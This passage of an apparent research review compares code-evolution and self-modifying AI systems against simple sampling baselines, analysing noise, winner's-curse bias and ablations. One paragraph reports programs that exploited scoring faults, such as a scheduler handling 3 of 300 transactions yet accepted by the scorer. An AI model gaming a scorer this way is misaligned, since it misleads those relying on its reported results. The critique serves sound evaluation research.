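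ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, because the three methods together cost over $70 each time. A score from a single run can be misleadingly high or low. In a separate test on circle packing with a sparse prompt, ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in only one run of three, so its score in the table may reflect luck. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three code-evolution systems 40 times on each of five tasks. On one task, one system, EvoX, had the lowest expected score from a single run but the highest score when they kept the best of all 40 runs.

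Poor configuration probably doesn't explain ShinkaEvolve's results. Gideoni and colleagues tuned some of its settings to improve its performance, and Lange, who led its development, helped with the runs. Risi works at Sakana AI, and Gideoni did part of the work as an intern there.

The kissing number problem is a clear exception to the pattern of close scores. The task is to find as many equal spheres as possible that touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record, but no method with a $20 budget got past 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, and on many problems its designers gave each new program the best construction so far and about 1,000 seconds to improve it. The gap could come from the budget, the set-up or the search method.

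### Expert hints and the formulation of the problem

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert hints: the best known score, a suggestion to place circles at the corners and edges, and the name of a suitable optimisation library. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with the sparse prompt. This suggests that the hints help, but six runs are very few. If the hints made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, there would be a 20% chance that all three hinted runs were among those four.

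The same hints didn't help the baselines. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and sequential sampling from 2.63590 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that people wrote the hints after watching ShinkaEvolve make mistakes, and that the hints therefore correct its particular weaknesses. In an earlier version of their experiment, independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's best packing within 1,000 samples when they gave it a function that computes the largest possible radii exactly.

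If hints in the prompt help one method more than another, testing both with a prompt written for one of them can make a gain from human knowledge look like a gain from the search procedure. Giving every method a sparse prompt avoids this, but it also removes the advantage of methods designed to use hints well.

#### A better formulation of the uncertainty inequality

The second test changed the problem itself. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Let A(f) be the smallest radius beyond which f is never negative. Mathematicians want the largest constant C such that

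A(f) × A(f̂) ≥ C

for every suitable f, so each example of f gives an upper bound on C. The standard formulation uses functions of the form

f(x) = e^(−πx²) Σₙ αₙ H₄ₙ(√(2π) x),

where the H₄ₙ are fixed polynomials and only the first four coefficients, α₀ to α₃, can differ from zero. Human mathematicians had reached a bound of 0.3523 this way. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all lowered it to 0.3521.

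Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight coefficients and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached a bound of 0.3482. The reformulation improved the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times the improvement from search under the old formulation.

This problem especially favours the claim that formulation matters more than search, because a clever search can add little when there are only a handful of coefficients. Gideoni and colleagues also restricted three other problems and found that all the methods again reached nearly the same scores. On the second autocorrelation inequality, for instance, where programs build a step function, ShinkaEvolve scored 0.868 and the baselines scored 0.867 with ten steps. With no limit on the steps, ShinkaEvolve led by 0.016 or more. So the methods score about the same when the search space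 is small enough for all of them to reach the best score it allows, but they can still differ in a larger one.

In *ImprovEvolve*, Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) found a similar benefit from human design on larger problems. They kept an existing evolutionary engine but had the model write three functions instead of a complete solver: one to create a starting solution, one to improve a solution and one to disturb it. A fixed, human-written loop then alternated between disturbing and improving the solution. On the second autocorrelation inequality, this raised the engine's score from 0.9478 to 0.9512. A human expert then edited the evolved program so that it could start from a later AlphaEvolve solution, and the edited program raised that solution's score from 0.96102 to 0.96258.

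People put similar work into AlphaEvolve. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems where it made discoveries and advised on how to formulate them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, describes months of effort to find the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. This work doesn't appear in any comparison of search methods because people finish it before the search begins.

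### Lucky winners among agent scaffolds

In the next test, each method designed an agent scaffold for AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. A scaffold could call GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, up to ten times per question. Each method scored its candidates on the 2024 questions, with three attempts per question, and Gideoni and colleagues tested the top-scoring scaffolds on the 2025 questions.

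In ShinkaEvolve's winning scaffold, three "experts" solve the problem in different styles, three reviewers criticise their solutions, and an editor writes the final answer. Lange and colleagues had reported that this scaffold beat a hand-designed majority vote over repeated answers. But Gideoni and colleagues found that on the 2025 questions, majority voting beat the scaffolds from ShinkaEvolve, from independent sampling and from ADAS, an earlier system for designing agents. From the 2024 questions to the 2025 questions, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for the automatically designed scaffolds, but only by about 5 for majority voting.

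With three attempts per question, independent sampling appeared to have found the best of the automatic designs, but that lead disappeared with ten attempts. One run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had an estimated 49% chance of beating one run of the sampled scaffold.

#### How much luck adds to the best score

Gideoni and colleagues estimate that each question needs over 60 attempts to bring the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy down to 0.5 percentage points. Random noise shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so with three attempts the standard deviation is

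σ = 0.5 × √(60/3) ≈ 2.2 points.

Suppose a method tests 50 equally good scaffolds. Their measured scores will still differ by chance, and the highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the winner's score will be about 2.25 × 2.2 = 5 points too high.

Real scaffolds do differ in quality. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation τ, and the best of n normal draws lies cₙ standard deviations above the mean, the average overstatement is

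cₙ σ² / √(σ² + τ²).

With n = 50 and τ equal to σ, the winner's score is still 3.6 points too high. Luck of this size could explain much of the extra fall in accuracy on the 2025 questions. The calculation covers only the randomness in the model's answers, not the chance that a scaffold happens to suit those 30 questions.

The proposed remedy is an evaluation cascade, in which every scaffold gets a short first test and only the top fifth get a second, longer one. With 50 scaffolds, three attempts per question in the first test and ten in the second, this takes 50 × 3 + 10 × 10 = 250 passes through the exam, half as many as testing all 50 scaffolds ten times. If the ten finalists are equally good and only the second test counts, the winner's score is about 2 points too high instead of 5. An unbiased score would still require a final test on new questions.

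Gideoni and colleagues also changed how they choose the winner. They pick the scaffold with the highest "probability of dominance", the chance that one run of it beats one run of every alternative, because a scaffold can have a higher average than another and still usually lose to it. For example, a scaffold that scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the rest of the time averages 20.8%. That is higher than the average of a scaffold that always scores 20%, but the first scaffold scores lower in nine runs out of ten. With both changes, independent sampling found a better scaffold, but it was only about as good as a majority vote over ten answers, which is a simple human design.

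### Machine-learning and programming contests

The other two domains also favoured simple methods. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, an agent designed for machine-learning competitions, on six of ten past competitions, with 24 hours for each. Independent sampling beat it on two. The model's first programs almost never ran, so neither baseline could have competed without an extra step, also designed by humans, in which the model repaired its code until it worked.

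Each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation contests, with 50 programs per method. Such short runs give ShinkaEvolve's archive little time to become useful. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve may also follow a poor approach for too long because it writes one program after another. Lange and colleagues had seen a related problem on these contests, where ShinkaEvolve's programs stayed close to their starting solution.

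### Where elaborate search does better

AlphaEvolve has produced results that no $20 baseline has. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which had stood for 56 years. A scheduling rule it discovered recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. But these results come from the whole set-up, including the human formulation of the problems, so they don't show that evolution was necessary.

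To test AlphaEvolve without evolution, Novikov and colleagues put the same starting program in every prompt instead of drawing programs from the archive. They ran this version three times each on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers, and it did worse than the full system on both. A version without the background material that people had written for the prompt also did worse on both. Evolution and human knowledge therefore both contributed on these two hard tasks.

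ShinkaEvolve's ablations on circle packing also support elaborate search. Its rule for choosing which program to edit beat both always editing the starting program and always editing the best program so far. Rejecting near-copies gave another substantial gain. However, the system's standard prompt for this problem contains the hints that made sampling worse in Gideoni and colleagues' test. If the ablations used that prompt, they may have understated how well simple sampling can do.

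#### Comparisons at equal token cost

Most comparisons give evolution and sampling the same number of programs. The prompts in code evolution contain earlier programs, so each attempt costs more. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in 600 logged runs and found that one evolved program cost about as many tokens as 5.7 independent samples. They then compared three evolutionary systems with independent sampling at equal token cost:

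| Model | Task | Advantage of evolution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Heilbronn triangles | 23% to 28% |
| GPT-5 mini | Four other tasks | −1% to 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heilbronn triangles | 17% to 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Circle packing | 1% to 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cloudcast (planning data transfers) | 53% to 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Transaction scheduling | 15% to 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | PRISM (scheduling for model servers) | 6% to 15% |

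This is the clearest evidence that evolutionary search can beat matched sampling. It also shows how much the result depends on the task and the model, since search's advantage on Cloudcast was at most 5% with GPT-5 mini. The budgets probably favoured sampling, because the evolutionary systems were still improving when the independent samples ran out.

Some apparent gains came from faults in the scoring. Choosing the highest-scoring program favors programs that exploit such faults as readily as it favors lucky ones. On transaction scheduling, one system at first seemed to beat sampling by a factor of five, but its highest-scoring program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the scorer accepted it. After Oved and colleagues excluded such programs, the advantage fell to 2%.

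#### Building on earlier programs without an archive

Oved and colleagues compared evolution only with independent sampling, so their results don't show whether evolution needs an elaborate archive or just some earlier programs to build on. Gideoni and colleagues tested sequential sampling, which builds on earlier programs chosen at random. On Heilbronn triangles, the problem where evolution most helped two of Oved and colleagues' models, sequential sampling scored 9% higher than independent sampling and slightly higher than ShinkaEvolve.

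Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested another simple method, which draws 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far, keeps the best result and repeats. With the same number of model responses, it beat drawing every edit from the starting program on circle packing and Erdős' problem, and made no clear difference on sums and differences of sets. It also slightly exceeded AlphaEvolve's circle-packing score. Lange and colleagues had found that always editing the best program stalls early, but Beck and colleagues' larger batches give many more chances to find an improvement on each program.

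They also tried training the model during the search with evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to the weights and then moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. On circle packing, this raised the average score of the model's programs but lowered the best score. Random changes without any learning found better programs, and repeated sampling from the unchanged model did better still. Making a model more reliable may therefore hurt a search that needs only one excellent program.

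Other training methods may work better. TTT-Discover, which also trains its model during the search, scored 0.380876 on Erdős' problem against Hill Sampling's 0.380898, where lower is better. But it used a much larger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. When Beck and colleagues switched Hill Sampling to another small model, its score improved to 0.380882, which closed about 70% of the gap.

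These results support building on earlier programs for some tasks. The evidence for complicated rules about which programs to build on is weaker, because the simplest rules often do just as well.

### A sampling baseline for self-editing agents

Most of these experiments, like the fixed-improver control, keep the component that proposes changes fixed, so they can't show what a system gains from improving that component.

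The results suggest a stricter baseline for systems such as DGM. The starting agent would make many separate edits, each starting from its original code, at the same total cost as the full search. Researchers would re-test the best few and measure the winner on new tasks. DGM's version without an archive does not provide this baseline, because its agents still built on one another. Sampling might do well, since the first successor supplied most of the gain in one ELITE run. It would fall behind if useful edits depended on earlier ones, as they seem to in the Heilbronn triangle problem.

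A few code-evolution systems modify part of their own search. AlphaEvolve's model can rewrite some of the instructions in its own prompts, and switching this off worsened its results on matrix multiplication. EvoX revises its selection rule as it runs, while a similar system, OpenEvolve, keeps its rule fixed. In Oved and colleagues' equal-token comparisons, EvoX tied with OpenEvolve on one of ten combinations of task and model and scored higher on eight. In those eight, EvoX's advantage over independent sampling was 1 to 10 percentage points larger than OpenEvolve's. This may be a small gain from learned self-modification, but the two systems also differ in other ways. Running EvoX with its first selection rule frozen would show how much of the difference comes from revising the rule.

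## Systems that change both their code and their weights

SIA, released in May 2026, changes both its code and its model's weights in one run, whereas self-editing agents such as DGM change only their code and systems such as SEAL change only their weights. Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) report in *SIA* that weight changes improved on the best scaffold in all three tasks they tried, but they did not test weight changes without the scaffold changes. On GPU kernels, where training seemed to help most, other researchers got much of the same gain from the same model with its weights frozen.

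### One run of SIA

SIA has three language-model components. The Meta-Agent and the Feedback-Agent both use Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent that does the task uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A run goes as follows:

1. The Meta-Agent reads the task description and any reference code, and writes the first scaffold.
2. The task agent attempts the task, and a verifier scores the result.
3. The Feedback-Agent reads the agent's code, its scores and the full log of what it did. It then decides whether to rewrite the scaffold or train the weights.
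4. A scaffold update leaves the weights fixed. A weight update trains a LoRA adapter by reinforcement learning and leaves the scaffold fixed.
5. The loop repeats until it has used up its budget of steps.

The Feedback-Agent is free to alternate, but in all three experiments it edited the scaffold until progress stalled and then switched to the weights.

People supplied the task description, the verifier, the reference code, the models, the adapter's rank and learning rate, and the training software. The Feedback-Agent chooses the training algorithm, but it picked established methods, such as PPO for the legal task and GRPO for denoising. It stays frozen, so it can't get better at choosing. Training makes the task agent better at writing solutions, not at modifying itself. SIA therefore has little learned self-modification, although it changes more of itself than SEAL or DGM. For future work,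 Hebbar and colleagues suggest training the Feedback-Agent to make better choices.

### Three tasks, with one condition missing

In the legal task, LawBench, the agent reads a summary of a Chinese criminal case and must pick the correct charge from a list of 191. In the second task, it writes a GPU kernel, a small program for a graphics processor, that performs one step of protein-structure prediction. In the third, it cleans up single-cell RNA data, which records gene activity in individual cells but misses many molecules. The agent starts from MAGIC, a standard method that fills the gaps using data from similar cells.

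| Task | Initial | Scaffold changes only | Scaffold and weights | Earlier best | Scaffold's share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% | 64% |
| GPU kernel (1,500 ÷ runtime in µs) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 | 1% |
| Denoising (score from 0 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 | 80% |

The last column is calculated from the scores, and the kernel's value depends on the scale used. In microseconds, the kernel's runtime fell from about 14,300 to 12,483 with scaffold changes and then to 1,017 with training, so the scaffold's share of the reduction is 14%.

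The table has no weights-only run, which would keep the first scaffold and train the weights for as long as SIA did. Without that run, these shares count any interaction between the scaffold and weight changes toward the weights, because the weight changes came second.

The comparison also doesn't control for extra attempts. During training, the model writes many more solutions, and SIA keeps the best. The scaffold-only score predates those attempts, so part of the later gain could come from sampling more solutions.

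On LawBench, the training reward came from running each candidate script on the 913 test cases, so 70.1% isn't a score on unseen cases. Luck alone can't explain a 20-point gain, since the best of 1,000 equally good scripts would score at most about 5 points too high by chance. But training may also have tuned the scripts to those particular cases, and measuring that effect would require new cases.

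### What the scaffold edits and the training changed

Hebbar and colleagues argue that scaffold edits mostly fix parsing, retries and how tool calls are dispatched, while weight updates add knowledge that no scaffold can supply. Their kernel experiment fits the claim about scaffold edits. The Feedback-Agent added a parser for compiler errors and a timing tool, and the kernel became only 1.14 times as fast.

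LawBench is an exception. There, the scaffold edits built a conventional text classifier that counts short sequences of characters in each case summary and feeds the counts to a linear model. Later edits tuned the sequence length and the strength of the model's regularisation. This change of method accompanied a 36.5-point gain. Such a classifier has to learn its weights from labelled cases, so even the "scaffold-only" system involved learning, though not in the language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scaffolds, so some of the gain may reflect what Claude already knew about text classification.

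In the denoising task, scaffold edits tuned MAGIC's settings and raised a poor initial score to MAGIC's published level. Training then added 0.048 to the score, which Hebbar and colleagues attribute to two lines of code that round the results to non-negative whole numbers. The scaffold edits never produced those lines, but a scaffold could contain them. Adding them to the best scaffold-only program would show in minutes how much of the gain needs the trained weights.

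### The same kernel task with frozen weights

The closest substitute for the missing control is an ablation of TTT-Discover, which uses the same base model and kernel task. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) trained gpt-oss-120b while it searched for a fast kernel. A human-written rule picks which earlier kernel each attempt builds on, favouring fast kernels and ones that have seldom been chosen. The table below gives the runtime of the best kernel from each of four versions, all of which made 25,600 attempts.

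| | Frozen weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt starts from scratch | 5,352 µs | 5,274 µs |
| Attempts build on earlier kernels | 2,061 µs | 1,203 µs |

Training alone cut the runtime by 1.5%, while training in which attempts could build on earlier kernels cut it by 42%. The human-designed search cut it by 61% without training. These figures come from single runs, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a weights-only version of SIA could have done badly on this task.

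The benefit of training also depended on what people told it to maximise. With the usual objective, average reward, the best kernel took 1,986 µs, hardly better than with frozen weights. Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead maximised

log E[e^(βR)],

where R is the reward and β controls how strongly the best attempts dominate. As β grows, the objective approaches the highest reward in the batch, which suits a search that needs only one excellent kernel. SIA's Feedback-Agent used the same kind of weighting for its kernels.

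SIA's best scaffold-only kernel took 12,483 µs. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' experiment, the frozen model produced a kernel more than twice as fast just by sampling repeatedly, and one six times as fast by building on earlier kernels. The starting code and timing software differed, so these ratios are approximate. Even so, SIA's scaffold-only condition was a weak baseline, and much of the apparent twelvefold speed-up from training could have come from a better search.

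Stronger models can match SIA's final kernel through search. *K-Search* (2026) ran 300 iterations, first with GPT-5.2 and then with Gemini 3 Pro, and reached a runtime of 1,030 µs, compared with SIA's 1,017 µs. That difference is too small to matter, since *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) measured a single kernel for this task at 1,111 µs during the search and 1,129 µs when it was re-measured.

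*SIA-W*, the ICML version of SIA, reports a much smaller gain from training on this task. Weight updates cut the kernel's runtime by 19% beyond scaffold changes, compared with 91.9% in the May paper. If the final kernel was about as fast as in the May paper, scaffold changes alone must have cut the runtime to roughly 1,260 µs. On LawBench, the gain from training fell less, from 20.1 points to 16.

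For denoising, Yuksekgonul and colleagues' results also suggest that training plays a modest role. On two datasets that the search hadn't used, an evolutionary search with frozen weights scored 0.70 and 0.71, while TTT-Discover, which trains the weights, scored 0.71 and 0.73. Their score combines two measures, so it isn't comparable with SIA's.

### SCAFFOLD: skills that move into the weights

SIA makes its two kinds of change in separate phases. SCAFFOLD, a web agent from September 2026 whose name has nothing to do with the general term, makes both in every round. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that can read screenshots, to carry out tasks such as ordering a product or editing a page. Each of five rounds works as follows:

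1. The agent attempts the tasks, and a verifier picks out the successes.
2. GPT-4o looks for at least two successes on similar tasks and writes a "skill", a short program with adjustable inputs that covers both. The skill must also work on a held-out example.
3. A new skill may call older ones. For example, a skill that buys the cheapest item in a category calls another that searches and filters, which in turn calls skills for typing and clicking. He and colleagues call this recursive composition.
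4. Every second round, a compaction step merges, rewrites or deletes skills.
5. Distillation fine-tunes the model on the successful attempts, together with the sequence of skills used in each, so that the model learns when to use them.

Compaction tries to minimise

F(L) = Σ |σ| + Σ min |parse(ζ | L)|,

where the first sum is the total length of the skills σ in library L. The second is the length of the shortest program that reproduces each past success ζ using those skills. The rule therefore favours a small library that still describes the successes briefly. After five rounds, it left 181 skills instead of about 470.

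On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on websites built to imitate real ones, SCAFFOLD succeeded on 42.7%. SkillWeaver, an earlier agent that also writes skills but keeps the model's weights fixed, succeeded on 29.1%.

SCAFFOLD's improver is also fixed, because GPT-4o writes every skill and doesn't learn from the results. Replacing GPT-4o with the open model Qwen2.5-72B lowered the score by only 1.9 points, but Qwen2.5-72B is still about ten times the size of the agent.

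### Why the drops add up to more than the gain

He and colleagues removed each component from the full system. In a separate experiment, they added the components to SkillWeaver one after another, in the order shown here. The numbers are percentage points on WebArena.

| Component | Loss when removed from the full system | Gain when added in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| At least two successes per skill | 4.6 | 2.8 for this and the next row |
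| Test on a held-out example | 3.7 | – |
| Recursive composition | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| Distillation | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| Compaction | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Total | 25.7 | 13.6 |

The losses add up to 25.7 points, although the full system is only 13.6 points better than SkillWeaver. He et al. attribute this to synergy between the components. For example, if two parts do nothing alone but add 10 points together, removing either one loses all 10, so the two losses sum to 20.

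More generally, let w(S) be the part of the gain that appears only when every component in the set S is present, beyond what its smaller subsets produce. Then

total gain = Σ w(S), and sum of single losses = Σ |S| × w(S),

where |S| is the number of components in the set. Single removals count an interaction between two components twice and one among three components three times. If all the interactions here were between pairs, they would make up 12.1 of the 13.6 points, and the components acting alone would supply only 1.5. This calculation treats SkillWeaver as SCAFFOLD with everything removed. It is really a separate system, so a stripped-down SCAFFOLD might score differently.

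Distillation can account for 31%, 41% or 59% of the gain, depending on the calculation. Removing it loses 8.0 points, which is 31% of the sum of all the losses and 59% of the total gain. Adding it in sequence gains 5.6 points, which is 41% of the total gain.

The two experiments together also supply a full two-by-two comparison of distillation and compaction, with the other components in place:

| | No distillation | Distillation |
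|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 34.0% | 39.6% |
| Compaction | 34.7% | 42.7% |

Compaction adds 0.7 points when the skills only appear in the prompt and 3.1 when the model also trains on them. The 2.4-point difference between these gains is just above its margin of error of about 2, assuming that all four versions vary between runs as much as the full system does. One explanation for the difference is that near-duplicate skills make the training examples less consistent.

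### Skills or repeated fine-tuning

Since distillation is the largest component, the gain might come from repeatedly fine-tuning on successful attempts rather than from the skills. To test this, He and colleagues kept the successful attempts the same and changed only how the model trained on them.

| Training on the same attempts | WebArena |
|---|---|
| None (skills in the prompt only) | 34.7% |
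| Fine-tuning on individual clicks and keystrokes | 38.6% |
| Fine-tuning with the skill plan included | 41.6% |
| Skill plan, plus practice at predicting the next skill | 42.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 3.9 of the 8.0 points gained from distillation, and training on the skills themselves accounts for the other 4.1. Even the 3.9 points may depend on skills, because the agent used skills to produce the successful attempts it was fine-tuned on.

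A loop modelled on STaR, with fine-tuning but no skill library, reached 30.4%. The table's caption lists it among the loops that used the same attempts, but He and colleagues attribute its low score to solving fewer hard tasks, which implies that it collected its own attempts. If so, comparing it with SCAFFOLD is a better test of fine-tuning as a complete alternative, but the two no longer share the same training data.

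Skills alone reached 34.7%, fine-tuning alone 30.4% and the two together 42.7%. The combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains if the untrained agent without skills scores below 22.4%. None of the four such agents in the comparison scored above 16.8%, and from a starting score in that range, the gains from skills and fine-tuning partly overlap. If the starting score is 16.8%, fine-tuning accounts for 31% of the total gain when added after the skills and 53% when added before them. The components may reinforce one another once a skill library exists, but fine-tuning alone can also provide a large part of what the library adds.

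### What a full factorial design would cost

A full factorial design, like Liu's test of five scaffold parts, would need 32 versions of SCAFFOLD. It would measure each interaction directly and give each component a Shapley value.

The factorial design would also measure each component's average effect more precisely, because every run contributes to every estimate. The full system's score has a standard deviation of 0.8 points between runs. With three runs per version, the measured difference between the full system and one reduced version has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. The factorial design would compare 48 runs with a component to 48 without it, reducing the margin to about 0.3 points.

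A complete WebArena run takes nearly 36 hours on eight A100 processors. The 96 runs would take about 144 days on one such machine, or 27,600 processor-hours. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, they would cost $55,000, excluding GPT-4o fees. However, according to the paper's ethics statement, a run takes about 36 processor-hours in total, which would reduce the computing cost to about $7,000. The removal experiment by He and colleagues, with six versions, would take 18 runs at the same number of repeats.

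Testing a well-chosen half of the 32 combinations would still measure the effect of every component and every pair of components, provided that interactions among three or more are small. SIA has only two kinds of change, so one more condition would complete its design.

### Parthenon Law: two models within 0.4 points

If human-designed structure determines most of the result, different models should perform similarly when they run the same loop. *Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, June 2026) reports a result of this kind for a legal agent that edits its scaffold but never its weights.

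In each round, the agent drafts legal documents and a separate model grades them against a hidden checklist. A learner model, which can't see the checklist, then proposes general changes to the agent's scaffold (its instructions, tools and legal reference material). The loop keeps a change only if the score rises. Geng and Liu ran ten rounds on ten hard tasks, once with GPT-5.4-mini and once with Claude Haiku 4.5, starting each run from an empty scaffold. GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 45.3% to 55.8%, and the two models finished within 0.4 points of each other. Geng and Liu take this as evidence that the loop produces a scaffold that transfers between models.

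The ten tasks contain 545 checklist items. Even if the items were independent, the difference between two scores near 55% would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so two models whose true scores differed by several points could easily finish this close. The loop also used scores on the same ten tasks to decide which changes to accept, and those scores varied by several points between rounds. Keeping the best score so far makes some of that noise look like improvement for both models.

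On all 1,251 tasks in the benchmark, Parthenon's additions widened the gap between the same two models and reversed their order. GPT-5.4-mini's score rose 13.8 points, from 68.2% to 82.0%, while Haiku's rose 6.2 points, from 71.6% to 77.8%. GPT-5.4-mini went from 3.4 points behind Haiku to 4.2 points ahead.

The near-tie is therefore weak evidence of the human-designed loop's influence. The two models may have scored about the same because the remaining checklist items in the ten tasks were hard for both. Running a different loop on the same tasks would help distinguish these explanations, and if it also finished near 56%, the tasks would be the more likely one. Giving each model the other's final scaffold on new tasks would test more directly whether the edits transfer.
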